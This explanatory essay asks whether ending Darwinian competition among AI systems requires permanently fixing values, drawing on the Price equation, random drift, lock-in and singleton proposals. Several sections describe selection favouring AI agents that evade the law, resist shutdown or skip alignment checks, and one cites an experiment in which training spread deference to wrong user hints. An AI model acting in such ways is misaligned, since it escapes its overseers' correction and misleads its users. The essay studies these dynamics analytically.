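# Does ending Darwinian competition among AI systems require fixing any particular values?

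## Selection among AI systems and why some want to end it

In Darwinian competition among AI systems, some systems leave more copies or successors than others, or gain more money and computing power, because of their traits. Biologists call this selection, and it does not require genes. Companies and their customers already decide which AI models to run in large numbers, which to build on and which to retire. If those decisions depend on how well a system competes, then over many rounds the surviving systems may come to have whatever aims compete best, even if nobody wanted those aims. Several writers on the long-term future have concluded that somebody should stop or at least restrain this process. A common objection is that stopping it means permanently fixing some set of values.

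### The three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for evolution by natural selection: the members of a population vary, later members resemble the earlier ones they derive from (inheritance), and different variants propagate at different rates (differential reproduction). The population can consist of finches, web browsers or religious doctrines.

Variation is the easiest of these conditions to find among AI systems. Rival companies' models differ, as do successive versions of one model, and customers who fine-tune a model (train it further on their own material) produce descendants with different habits and perhaps different aims. Inheritance takes more forms than it does in biology. A copy of a model is exact, and a fine-tuned descendant keeps most of the original. Even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors, because the company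 reuses architectures, data and training environments, and the resemblance may be closer if an older model wrote some of the code or training data. Differential reproduction can be measured by counting how many copies of each model are running and how many descendants developers derive from it. An agent with a budget, such as a trading program that pays for its own servers out of its profits, can spend money on running more copies of itself, so growth in its resources also counts as reproduction.

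The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, puts this in one line. Let z be some trait, measured for each member of a population, and let w be the number of successors the member leaves, or the factor by which its resources grow. The average trait changes from one round to the next by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first term measures selection and is nonzero only if the trait is correlated with the number of successors. The second term includes every change in the trait between a member and its own successors, whatever the cause.

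Suppose two kinds of trading agent start with equal resources. The first reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a month. The second spends a little on something its owner enjoys and grows by 9 per cent. Let z be 1 for the first kind and 0 for the second, and assume that neither kind changes over time. The covariance between z and the growth factor is 0.0025, and the average growth factor is 1.095, so the first kind's share rises from 50 per cent to about 50.23 per cent in a month, a change few people would notice. After 500 months, a little over forty years, the second kind holds about one per cent of the total, even though it has grown every month.

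### What might win

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here describes the effects of behaviour, not its motives. A lion that kills the cubs of rival males spreads his own genes without intending to. Among AI agents, the advantage would often come from having more options. An agent that merely avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, and when those extra options are profitable, it earns more and its design spreads. An agent that is hard to switch off also outlasts one that is easy to switch off. A company that refuses to build such agents falls behind companies that do, so one careful developer cannot stop the trend.

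Altruism can also evolve, as in vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours. Hendrycks thought most of the mechanisms behind such behaviour would not lead AIs to help humans, because reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer in return and kin selection favours only relatives. He put more hope in incentives, in consciences that designers build into agents, and in institutions that let cooperators join together against cheats.

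The first premise seems weaker than the second. Hendrycks supported it with the history of the field, in which developers gave up the legible rules of IBM's chess program Deep Blue for self-taught networks that performed better but whose workings they understand poorly. This is good evidence that people will trade transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence that the resulting systems become selfish. One reply is that AI systems resemble livestock more than wildlife, since people choose which traits succeed.

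Competition can also end badly when no one cheats. *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), describes two futures in which efficiency alone causes the harm. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads (human minds running on computers after a detailed scan of the brain) hand over arithmetic, then language, then the management of their own lives to specialised modules. Uploads who keep doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose out to the rest. The resulting society could be rich and technically brilliant but contain no conscious beings. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but spend their lives on repetitive toil, because friendship and play no longer help them compete.

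Bostrom took this prospect seriously despite the leisure people have today, because he thought the present is out of evolutionary equilibrium. Most people do not try to maximise their number of descendants, and human children take years to mature, so wealth has been able to outgrow population. An upload could copy itself almost at once. Its population might double in days, and average income would then fall towards subsistence unless someone limited the copying. Bostrom also gave reasons to doubt that play and art would survive as signals of quality that are hard to fake, like the peacock's tail. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and an upload that copies itself needs no mate. Letting an auditor inspect its mind directly might also take fewer resources than proving its worth through a display such as dance.

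He did not predict either future. He wrote that there is no strong reason for or against assuming that the fitness landscape slopes this way, and that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind.

Bostrom uses "outcompeted" in two senses. The losers may run out of resources and die, or they may survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks, as happens to the trading agents that grow at 9 per cent. Bostrom counted the second outcome as a disaster too, because the winners would use up resources that could have gone to something better. That judgement depends on caring about the total amount of value in the world, so someone content with a flourishing enclave would be less alarmed.

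In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's past example, the rise of agriculture, is a plausible precedent. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than foragers, but farmland fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. After some thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed. Many practices that put groups at a competitive disadvantage persist today, which seems to be evidence against the pattern. Assadi suspects that this is temporary, because technology now changes so fast that an advantageous practice stops being advantageous before it can spread everywhere. If technological change ever slowed enough, selection would again have time to spread such practices.

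### Races that agreement can end, and values that refuse it

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that earlier writing had often conflated. The first, which he called negative-sum dynamics, is competition that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. Arms races are the standard example. A more exotic example is a race to colonise space in which each party burns most of the resources it reaches in order to arrive first. All the parties would rather go slower. The solution is an agreement they can trust, which none of them opposes but which may be very hard to reach.

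The other problem would remain even under a perfect agreement among everyone willing to sign one. It arises when the strategy-stealing assumption, named by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, fails. The assumption is that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy any strategy their rivals use and differ only in what they do with the resources they gain. For example, a utilitarian competing with a machine that wants only paperclips can fight, save or bargain in the same way as the machine, because both want resources for later use.

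An agent that values growth and resources for their own sake might burn an entire new galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. Carlsmith called such power-maximising values "locust-like", then regretted the insult. The utilitarian will not copy this strategy, because it destroys the galaxy the utilitarian wants to use. Even the paperclip machine would sign a treaty against it, but the power-maximiser would not, because it loses nothing it values through the waste. The assumption can also fail in milder ways. Some agents will lie where others refuse to, and an agent that does not mind what its successors value can avoid the work of checking.

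Carlsmith was unsure how much of this is real. It depends on whether burning galaxies increases speed and whether a small defender in space can hold off a large attacker, which are both questions of physics. He also doubted that a world of power-maximisers would be as empty as people assume, since its inhabitants would need great intelligence and might well be conscious. He still thought that the best futures require considerable constraint on such values, but he found the constraint itself frightening.

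How far people must fix values depends on why they want to end the competition. A treaty against a wasteful race can leave each signatory's values unchanged, but a defence against power-maximising values has to keep some values from arising or growing strong.

### How far the conditions hold in late 2026

Variation and inheritance plainly hold. Differential reproduction does too, but it depends on people, since companies decide what to release and buyers decide what to use. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of model ability, while OpenAI kept its strongest security model for customers it had approved.

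AI systems are doing more of the work of making their successors, though. Most of the detailed figures come from one company, Anthropic, and several are self-reported. Its model Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's systems, a figure repeated in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports another self-assessment, in which "leads" is the company's word.

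METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but found that human researchers were still in control and that the models served largely as assistants. Staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That is hard to reconcile with a twofold gain in overall pace, which is a reason to discount such self-ratings. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment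 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic has since told investors that it has met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor without human involvement but may be able to in the near future. When a new model advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using it for research on later models, except for safety work.

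Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which shows the competitive pressure between companies. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company can verify the delay. It also quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Selection on AI systems is therefore real in late 2026, but human decisions determine how a system's traits affect its number of successors. The populations Hendrycks imagined, in which generations pass in minutes with nobody watching, remain a forecast.

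### Drift, lock-in and the singleton

Value drift is value change that nobody chose and that the holders of the earlier values would not endorse. A population's values can drift even if no member's values change. For example, if law-abiding agents lose market share to unscrupulous ones, the average agent becomes less scrupulous.

Bostrom argued that local restraint does not stop this kind of drift. A country that favours leisure over output falls behind countries that do not, and selection continues between countries. He concluded that only a singleton, a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level, could control the process. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code shared widely enough to enforce itself. Assadi sees two possible ways out besides world government: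 strong coordination among many powers, and a defensive advantage so large that a community can ignore its competitors. Bostrom warned that creating a singleton might raise the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

That danger is an extreme case of lock-in. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) say that a feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Global value lock-in applies this idea to values. Powerful actors might adopt any of many different values before the lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and any of them is very unlikely to adopt one from outside it. This state must last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the future is.

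The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in in 2020 as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it requires deciding whose ability to make changes counts, which is awkward if the beings in charge were built to dislike certain changes. They acknowledge as a drawback that their own definition covers both a rash ruler who imposes a first guess and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. Their definition also applies regardless of cause, so competition that reliably ended with power-maximisers in charge would count as lock-in.

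Under a halt on selection, no AI lineage would gain copies or resources by outcompeting another, which would remove the pressure behind this kind of drift. Someone would have to enforce the halt for as long as anyone might defect. An authority able to do this could perhaps also lock in its own values, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make such lock-in technically feasible. This raises the question of whether escaping drift requires accepting lock-in.

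## Stopping differential reproduction is not the same as stopping value change

A halt on selection limits how many successors each AI system leaves, or how fast its resources grow. It places no limit on what those successors value. The claim that ending competition means fixing values runs these two things together, and the Price equation keeps them apart:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

As before, z is a trait and w is the number of successors a system leaves, including itself if it is still running in the next round. A bar marks an average over the population. If z is 1 for a system that cares about humans and 0 for one that does not, z̄ is the share of caring systems. Δz without the bar is the difference in z between a single system and its own successors, and E(w Δz) is the average of w Δz over all systems. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of wz minus the product of w̄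 and z̄.

Biologists call Cov(w, z) / w̄ the selection term and E(w Δz) / w̄ the transmission term. As Gardner explains in *Price's equation made clear* (2020), the equation follows from definitions alone. Critics consider it trivial for that reason, and Gardner replies that people new to the subject still need to learn it. Because the equation is an identity, it predicts nothing by itself. It shows that values could still change after a halt, but not how much they would.

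### A worked example

In a population of 100 systems, 50 care about humans (z = 1) and leave one copy each. The other 50 do not (z = 0) and leave 1.5 copies each on average, perhaps because they spend on growth the money that caring would cost. No system changes its values. The next round contains 50 caring systems and 75 uncaring ones, so the caring share falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In the equation, w̄ is 1.25 and the covariance is 0.5 − 1.25 × 0.5 = −0.125, which gives a selection term of −0.1. The transmission term is zero.

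Now suppose that an authority gives every system exactly one successor. Then w is 1 for all of them and the selection term is zero. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the uncaring systems, ten of the fifty, come to care about humans after reflection. The share of caring systems rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the next round. The transmission term accounts for the whole rise, so values are still changing even though competition has ended.

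Freezing values would be a separate decision, requiring a further rule such as a ban on retraining or a requirement that each successor match its predecessor. It would also be more demanding than setting the transmission term to zero, because that term is an average. If ten caring systems had stopped caring in the same round, they would have cancelled out the ten that started caring, although a fifth of the population had changed. A freeze requires Δz to be zero for every system and every trait that counts as a value. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, makes a similar complaint about averages and rewrites the equation to follow the whole distribution of types.

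If selection and reflection operate together, the uncaring systems leave 75 successors, of which 15 change their minds, and the caring share ends at 65 out of 125, or 0.52. The selection term is still −0.1, but the transmission term rises from 0.1 to 0.12 because it also includes w, which gives more weight to changes of mind among the uncaring systems, since they leave more successors. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) discusses another way of dividing the total, favoured by the philosopher Samir Okasha, which moves all the effects of reproduction into one term. Here it would give a selection term of −0.08 and a transmission term of 0.1. When every system has exactly one successor, both methods give 0 and 0.1.

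Because the transmission term is weighted by fitness, w, halting selection can increase that term as well as remove the selection term. *Natural selection. IV* describes a hypothetical population in which very sick individuals would pass on badly distorted traits but never reproduce, so the distortion doesn't affect the population's average. If a rule gave every individual one successor, the distortion would affect the average. Whether AI values would decay in this way is an empirical question.

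### What happens between a system and its successor

*The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) uses the transmission term for every evolutionary force other than selection. Among AI systems, the term covers events as different as copying error, learning, persuasion, redesign and reflection.

Copying error, the nearest equivalent of genetic mutation, is probably the least important source of value change for software, because a computer can check a copy against its original bit by bit. It matters more when a company trains a new model and tries to give it the character of the old one. The company may get this slightly wrong each time, and such small errors are hard to notice.

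Learning can change what a system does as a by-product of making it better at something else. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a language model on multiple-choice arithmetic by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score depended only on whether the answer was correct. In most runs, each question came with a hint from a user. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or when there were no hints, it was largely indifferent to wrong ones. Deference to the user was never directly rewarded, but it spread because deferential answers were often also correct. The researchers call this trait hitchhiking. The model was tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters, and deferring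 to hints is a habit and perhaps not a value, but a similar process could plausibly affect values.

The experiment also shows that whether a change counts as selection or transmission depends on what is counted as the population. Soubki and colleagues applied the Price equation inside the training run. Their population consisted of question-and-answer pairs, and fitness, w, was the factor by which a training step changed each pair's probability. A deferential answer stays deferential whichever version of the model gives it, so the transmission term was zero and the whole change was selection. On a scale where 1 means that the model follows every wrong hint, their running total of estimated selection terms came within 0.033 of the measured change. If the population is whole models instead, one model went in and one came out, so there was no selection and the whole change was transmission.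 Halting selection among AI lineages therefore does not stop selection inside training, unless somebody also restricts training.

Persuasion also changes a population's values without copying any system or changing the number of systems. Persuasive ideas can then spread at the expense of less persuasive ones. This is a kind of selection among ideas, and it continues even after selection among the systems that hold them has stopped.

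In redesign, a developer, an owner or the system itself decides what the successor will be like. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population of programs that design their own descendants, while humans decide only how much computing power each program's descendants get. The humans set w, but Δz depends on the programs. If the humans gave every program's descendants the same amount of computing power, no design would spread faster than another by performing better, but each generation could still differ from the last.

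Reflection is the deliberate revision of values through argument, evidence and experience, as with the ten systems in the example. Of the sources of value change, it is the one that people who want to halt selection are most likely to want to keep.

### Endorsed and unendorsed change

The transmission term in the Price equation is the same whether systems change their minds or have their values corrupted. If a hacker had overwritten the goals of the ten uncaring systems, or an owner had retrained them against their wishes, the term would still have been 0.1. Someone who cares about humans might be just as pleased with the result, but the ten systems, if they could object, would see a large difference between changing their minds and having their goals changed for them.

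A natural test of a value change is whether the holder of the earlier values would endorse it. It seems better to ask this beforehand, and about the process of change rather than the result alone. Asking afterwards is not much use, because successful brainwashing leaves its victim content. If we ask beforehand about the result alone, even a change brought about by a good argument would count as damage, since the holder of almost any value will object to losing it. For example, a judge who believes in long prison sentences may want to hear the evidence against them and change her mind if it is good. She endorses that process without endorsing the new opinion in advance, but would not feel the same about a drug that made her lenient.

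Reflection usually passes this test, and copying error almost never does. Persuasion could pass if it works by evidence, or fail if it works by flattery and repetition. Redesign is harder to classify. When an owner gives a system new goals, the change is not value drift, because drift is change that nobody chose, but the system may still have opposed it. The deference that Soubki and colleagues produced is closer to drift, since the scoring rule rewarded only correct answers. It may make little sense to ask whether such a small model would have endorsed the change, but a developer who wanted a reliable arithmetic tutor would not have endorsed it.

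An authority that has halted selection can therefore do more than freeze values or let them change freely. It could try to block unendorsed changes and permit endorsed ones, in which case values might still change a great deal. The two kinds of change would be hard to tell apart in practice, since a corrupted system might also report that it had thought carefully and changed its mind.

### Kinds of halt

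The simplest way to stop differential reproduction is to ban reproduction, so that existing systems keep running but nobody makes more. If none of them ever fails, they all have the same fitness (w = 1). But machines do fail, and owners may repair some more readily than others. If owners prefer to repair obliging systems, for instance, those systems will make up a growing share of the survivors. A ban on reproduction therefore does not stop selection if a system's chance of survival depends on its values.

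Giving each system exactly one successor closes this gap, because failed systems also get replacements. The selection term is then zero for every trait in every round, and no lineage can disappear. However, the population cannot grow, and a lineage that does harm still gets its successor.

A rule that every lineage must grow at the same rate lets them all expand without changing their shares. If every lineage's resources grow by 9 per cent a month, w is 1.09 for all of them and the covariance is zero. For the two kinds of trading agent described earlier, somebody would have to remove, every month, the extra growth of the kind that reinvests everything. The rule also suits money and computing power better than whole systems, since a single system cannot become 1.09 systems. An authority could hand out occasional extra copies by lottery, but luck would then affect the shares.

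Under a rule of equal expected success, no system's traits give it better prospects than the others, but some systems will leave more successors by luck. This may be the easiest rule to defend as fair, and it meets the definition of a halt because no system gains by outcompeting another. The population's values will still change under it, even if no system ever changes its mind.

### Random drift

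Biologists call change of this kind random drift, or genetic drift when it affects genes. In the earlier example of 100 systems, half of them caring, suppose the total stays at 100. In each round, every place in the next generation is filled by a copy of a system drawn at random from the current one. A system may leave several copies or none, but each leaves one on average.

The expected share of caring systems in the next round is 0.5. The actual share has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), so it typically moves by about five percentage points, and nothing pulls it back. If it falls to 0.45, the expected share in the following round is 0.45. Sooner or later it reaches 0 or 1 and stays there, because the other kind no longer exists to be copied. Population geneticists call this fixation. The probability that the caring systems take over equals their current share, so it is one half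 at the start. For N systems and a starting share p, the average wait until one kind has taken over is approximately

−2N [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

rounds. That is about 139 rounds for 100 systems and nearly 14,000 for 10,000. *Structural Drift* applies the same mathematics to sequential learning, where sampling likewise carries the process to an end state although the expected change is zero.

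Drift also means that a nonzero covariance does not prove selection. If the caring systems happen to leave 53 copies in one round and the uncaring ones 47, Cov(w, z) / w̄ is 0.03, although caring had nothing to do with it. Gardner takes luck out of the selection term by defining w as a system's expected number of successors instead of its actual number. Philosophers disagree about whether selection and drift are two processes. Jeler's *Two kinds of drift?* describes one camp that defines selection as sampling that discriminates between individuals and drift as sampling that does not, and another that regards them as two aspects of a single process. Whichever camp is right, a halt designed to treat every trait alike can still let luck eliminate some of them.

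Giving every system the same expected number of copies may not remove selection completely. Rice (2008) notes in *A stochastic version of the Price equation* that the direction of evolution depends on the variability of reproductive success as well as its average. Suppose one system always leaves two copies and its only rival leaves one or three with equal probability. Both leave two on average, but the steady system's share of the next round is either two thirds or two fifths, which averages 53 per cent, so steadiness has an advantage. The advantage is small in a large population if the risks are independent, but a strict halt to selection would have to equalise risks too.

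If no system's values can change, a lottery eventually leaves the population with a single set of values that nobody chose. Change within lineages can prevent this. If each of the 100 systems had a 1 per cent chance per round of switching to the other set of values, both sets would be present nearly all the time. Under this sort of halt, a ban on value change would help to destroy the existing mix of values.

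### The four combinations

Selection and value change within lineages can occur independently. Selection alone can shift a population's average values a long way, even if no system ever revises its aims. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) simulates this with six types of AI, each with a fixed pattern of behaviour. The types start in equal numbers, and over 200 generations selection establishes the one best suited to growth. The alignment that people observe early on may therefore differ considerably from what selection ultimately sustains.

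With both on, the result resembles the present AI industry, in which customers and companies decide which models to run and companies also retrain them. Harris's model gives a reason to doubt that this sort of competition keeps values open. Suppose every program has at least a small probability, η, of designing a "locked" copy of itself, which is equally successful and produces only copies of itself. If success has an upper limit, locked lineages take over the entire population. For example, if η is 0.1 and the limit is two successors per round, the unlocked population loses at least a tenth of its successors to locked lineages, so it grows by a factor of at most 1.8 a round, while a locked lineage near the limit grows by almost 2. Competition then freezes designs, presumably including their values, without anybody deciding to. If success has no upper limit, new designs can keep overtaking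 the old locked ones. The locking condition is a strong assumption, and Harris leaves out communication and strategy among AI systems, so the result shows only that this could happen.

Even if no system changes its aims and no lineage gains by outcompeting another, the population's values stay fixed only if chance cannot change each kind of system's share of the population. An institution could ensure this by keeping a fixed set of models running, replacing each failed one with an exact copy and never retraining any of them. If a lottery decided which model to copy as a replacement, the shares would drift until only one kind of system was left.

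The remaining combination is value change without selection, as in the round where every system had one successor and ten changed their minds. A rough human parallel is a court with a fixed number of judges, where no judge gains seats by winning arguments but the court's view of the law can shift as its members persuade one another. The equation permits this combination but does not show that anyone could maintain it. Some systems might come to value breaking the rule that keeps their numbers equal.

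## The case that ending competition means fixing values

A halt on selection lasts only if somebody stops the systems that would break it. A critic can therefore argue that, although the Price equation separates ending selection from fixing values, any real authority would have to fix values to maintain the halt. There are four arguments for this view, and they differ in how much anyone would have to fix.

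### Enforcement

An authority that stops lineages from outcompeting one another has to decide what counts as competing. That decision cannot be neutral between values, because some values cannot be satisfied without growth. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and regards high fertility as a sign of God's blessing. He cites research from the 1950s in which the average Hutterite woman had nine children. If a group of AI systems held similar beliefs about copying themselves, a rule of one successor each would forbid their central religious duty, while hardly affecting systems with little desire to multiply.

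A defender of the halt can reply that the rule restricts what systems do and leaves their beliefs alone. The copying sect could still believe that copying is holy and try to persuade others. A country can likewise forbid theft by law without checking whether its citizens envy their neighbours.

This reply assumes that the authority can safely wait until somebody breaks the rule. Otherwise, it has to prevent dangerous variants from arising. Bostrom argued that eliminating copying errors would not be enough, because new variants also appear when minds exchange parts, add new abilities, grow up or hear new ideas, and nobody may be able to predict the results. To be sure of preventing every dangerous variant, he argued, a society might have to become completely static, with no individual experimentation, enhancement or social reorganisation, which would fix values along with nearly everything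 else.

Bostrom called this strategy a non-starter. He considered such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself and expected the strategy to fail. Some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure for an advantage, and he saw no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He thought prevention could still play an auxiliary role, such as through laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values. The singleton he proposed could permit novelty because it would keep the power to intervene later if a development turned malignant.

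Whether a later intervention comes soon enough depends on how fast the variant grows. Suppose a new kind of agent starts with a millionth of the resources held by the rest of the world combined, and doubles them every day. It matches the rest of the world after about 20 days. An inspector who counts copies every day has plenty of time to act, but one who counts them once a month may arrive too late. If the agents can hide their growth, or can attack before they grow, counting copies is not enough. The authority would then have to look for dangerous aims in advance, which would require a list of forbidden aims.

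Such a list could still be short. The enforcement argument therefore seems to show that somebody must uphold a rule about growth, and perhaps that a few values must be excluded from power. It gives no reason to prescribe anyone's other values.

It also assumes a central enforcer. Assadi's two alternatives to world government, strong coordination and a large defensive advantage, would not need one. But a defensive advantage could fix who holds territory. In Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that if defence stays much easier than attack, whoever holds territory at the start may hold it indefinitely.

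### Entrenchment

Even a narrow rule against competition has to last. Suppose the chance of repeal is one in a thousand each year, which would be low for a human institution. The rule would then have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. A single repeal might also be irreversible, because the winners of the renewed competition could refuse to restore the rule. So it seems that the enforcer must always want to keep the rule and must resist anyone who tries to change its mind.

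MacAskill describes how this could work. The founders train an AI to understand a constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, then give it control over the police and the army. They store copies in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still follow the constitution. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret the American constitution.

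The enforcer does not have to be secure from the start. A government that is safe for ten years can use them to make itself safe for the next twenty, and then for forty, which MacAskill calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. Bostrom had a similar idea for a singleton that spreads through space. Every colonist would have a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on, and checks would become stricter as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. For lasting security, the risks must not only approach zero but shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. If the chances of failure in successive periods were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving the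 first n periods would be 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero as n grows.

The best reply is that something must be permanent, but it may not have to be much. Germany's constitution puts a few principles beyond amendment and lets parliament change most of the rest. *AGI and Lock-in* says it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A permanent enforcer with a narrow goal could keep competition from resuming while the people under it changed their minds about everything else.

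They could not reverse the halt, however, even if everybody came to believe after long thought that competition should resume. The enforcer would also have a motive to read its mandate broadly, since a persuasive book against the halt makes repeal more likely. MacAskill warns that a world which commits only to minimal moral norms might move inexorably towards a more thoroughgoing lock-in, and this is one way that could happen. He also describes the temptation to go further on purpose. A ruler who fears that fascists might someday take over may think it reckless to leave any important value unprotected. That fear gives rulers a motive to fix a full set of values, but the halt does not require one. The entrenchment argument supports one permanent rule, which would be a real burden on anyone who might later reject it.

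If values stopped giving their holders a competitive advantage, nobody would need to keep enforcing the rule that halts selection among them, either. But values might then stop changing for other reasons.

### Stability by default

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that the world's values could stabilise without much deliberate effort if four conditions held together, a combination they call "not very unlikely". The first is technological maturity, when people have invented all the major technologies. New inventions have often changed values, as when the printing press helped spread Protestantism, and such shocks would end after maturity.

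The second condition is that people stop dying of old age, so that new generations no longer replace old ones. How much this matters is unclear. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

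The third condition is that people can easily and reliably give an AI system any goal they like. The fourth is that AI systems are equally good at gaining money, power and knowledge whatever their final goals are. If the fourth held, selection on values would largely stop, even without an authority enforcing this. The other three would remove several reasons for values to change between generations.

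The fourth condition is the most doubtful, because an agent that does not care what its successors value can skip the work of checking them. If alignment took little work, skipping it would save little, but small advantages compound. A growth advantage of 0.01% a year would halve a rival's relative size in about 7,000 years, which is short compared with the millions of years at issue.

The suggestion about default stability is a side remark in a longer, three-step argument that *deliberate* stability is feasible. The first step is to preserve a detailed specification of some values. Writing does this poorly, since nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma they never considered. An AI that had learned the values thoroughly, or an emulation of a human brain, could answer such questions, and digital error correction would keep the stored copy intact.

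The second step is to build an institution out of AI systems that faithfully pursue those values. This requires solving only an easier form of the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. Human-level systems would be good enough, and they would not have to perform as well as unaligned ones, because the institution could ban its competitors. To limit drift, the institution could start an unchanged copy of the original AI for every hard decision, or give several copies the same evidence in different orders and let them discuss it. It could also reset its AI workers often and have copies that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot.

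In the third step, the institution protects itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume here that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, which a large majority of the world's powers might agree to grant it. It could keep backups all over the Earth and watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival, though an alien civilisation might still defeat it.

They regard the first and third steps as solid and the second as less certain, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution that accepted complete stagnation could achieve it. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

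These arguments concern what somebody could do, and give little evidence that anybody would want to do it. An institution able to preserve a whole moral code for a million years could also preserve just one rule against outgrowing one's neighbours. The same reply applies to default stability. Under all four conditions, people who never died could still persuade one another, and easy alignment would let them build successors that keep thinking about ethics as easily as successors with a fixed set of values. MacAskill includes among the values that might persist those "that contain a recipe for how they might reflect and change over time".

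The second step does give the stronger conclusion some support. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their methods for preventing drift would also suppress changes that come from reflection and learning. If an experienced copy reaches a conclusion that an unchanged copy rejects, the institution may be unable to tell whether the experienced copy has learned something or been corrupted. A cautious institution would side with the unchanged copy, and in the extreme case it would stop all philosophy that might unsettle its values. An enforcer that must never drift, and cannot distinguish drift from reflection, therefore has a reason to freeze all of its own values.

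That reason does not obviously extend to the population an institution governs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution run by reliably aligned AI systems would have little need to control which ideas other people spread, because those people could not threaten it. They allow an exception if hearing certain arguments could destabilise the AI systems.

### Parity

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion while objecting to people who fear AI. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) summarises the core argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, roughly as follows. The process that produced a mind is a poor guide to what it will want in new circumstances. For example, it would have been very hard to predict from natural selection that people would like sucralose or sex with contraception.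 So nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful, and most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us. Joyful minds are also rare among possible minds, so the surviving AIs would probably embody little of value.

Hanson objected that this argument about AI proves far too much, because it applies to any descendants whom training or natural selection has changed. If we divide such creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", then by the same reasoning we should expect them to kill us, because they will be stronger than us and we cannot predict what they will want. People who accept the argument about AI would then seem committed to preventing any large group of changed descendants, including human ones.

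Some people had told Hanson that AI differs because its values may change faster. He answered that human culture also changes values fairly quickly, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than the number of events the creatures live through. Others thought human desires were less pliable than those of AIs, but he thought culture makes people quite pliable too. He avoided the conclusion by doubting the premises. He thinks that joy is probably common, that a mind's training predicts something about its later wants, and that people may have a long time to react to AI behaviour and reward what they like.

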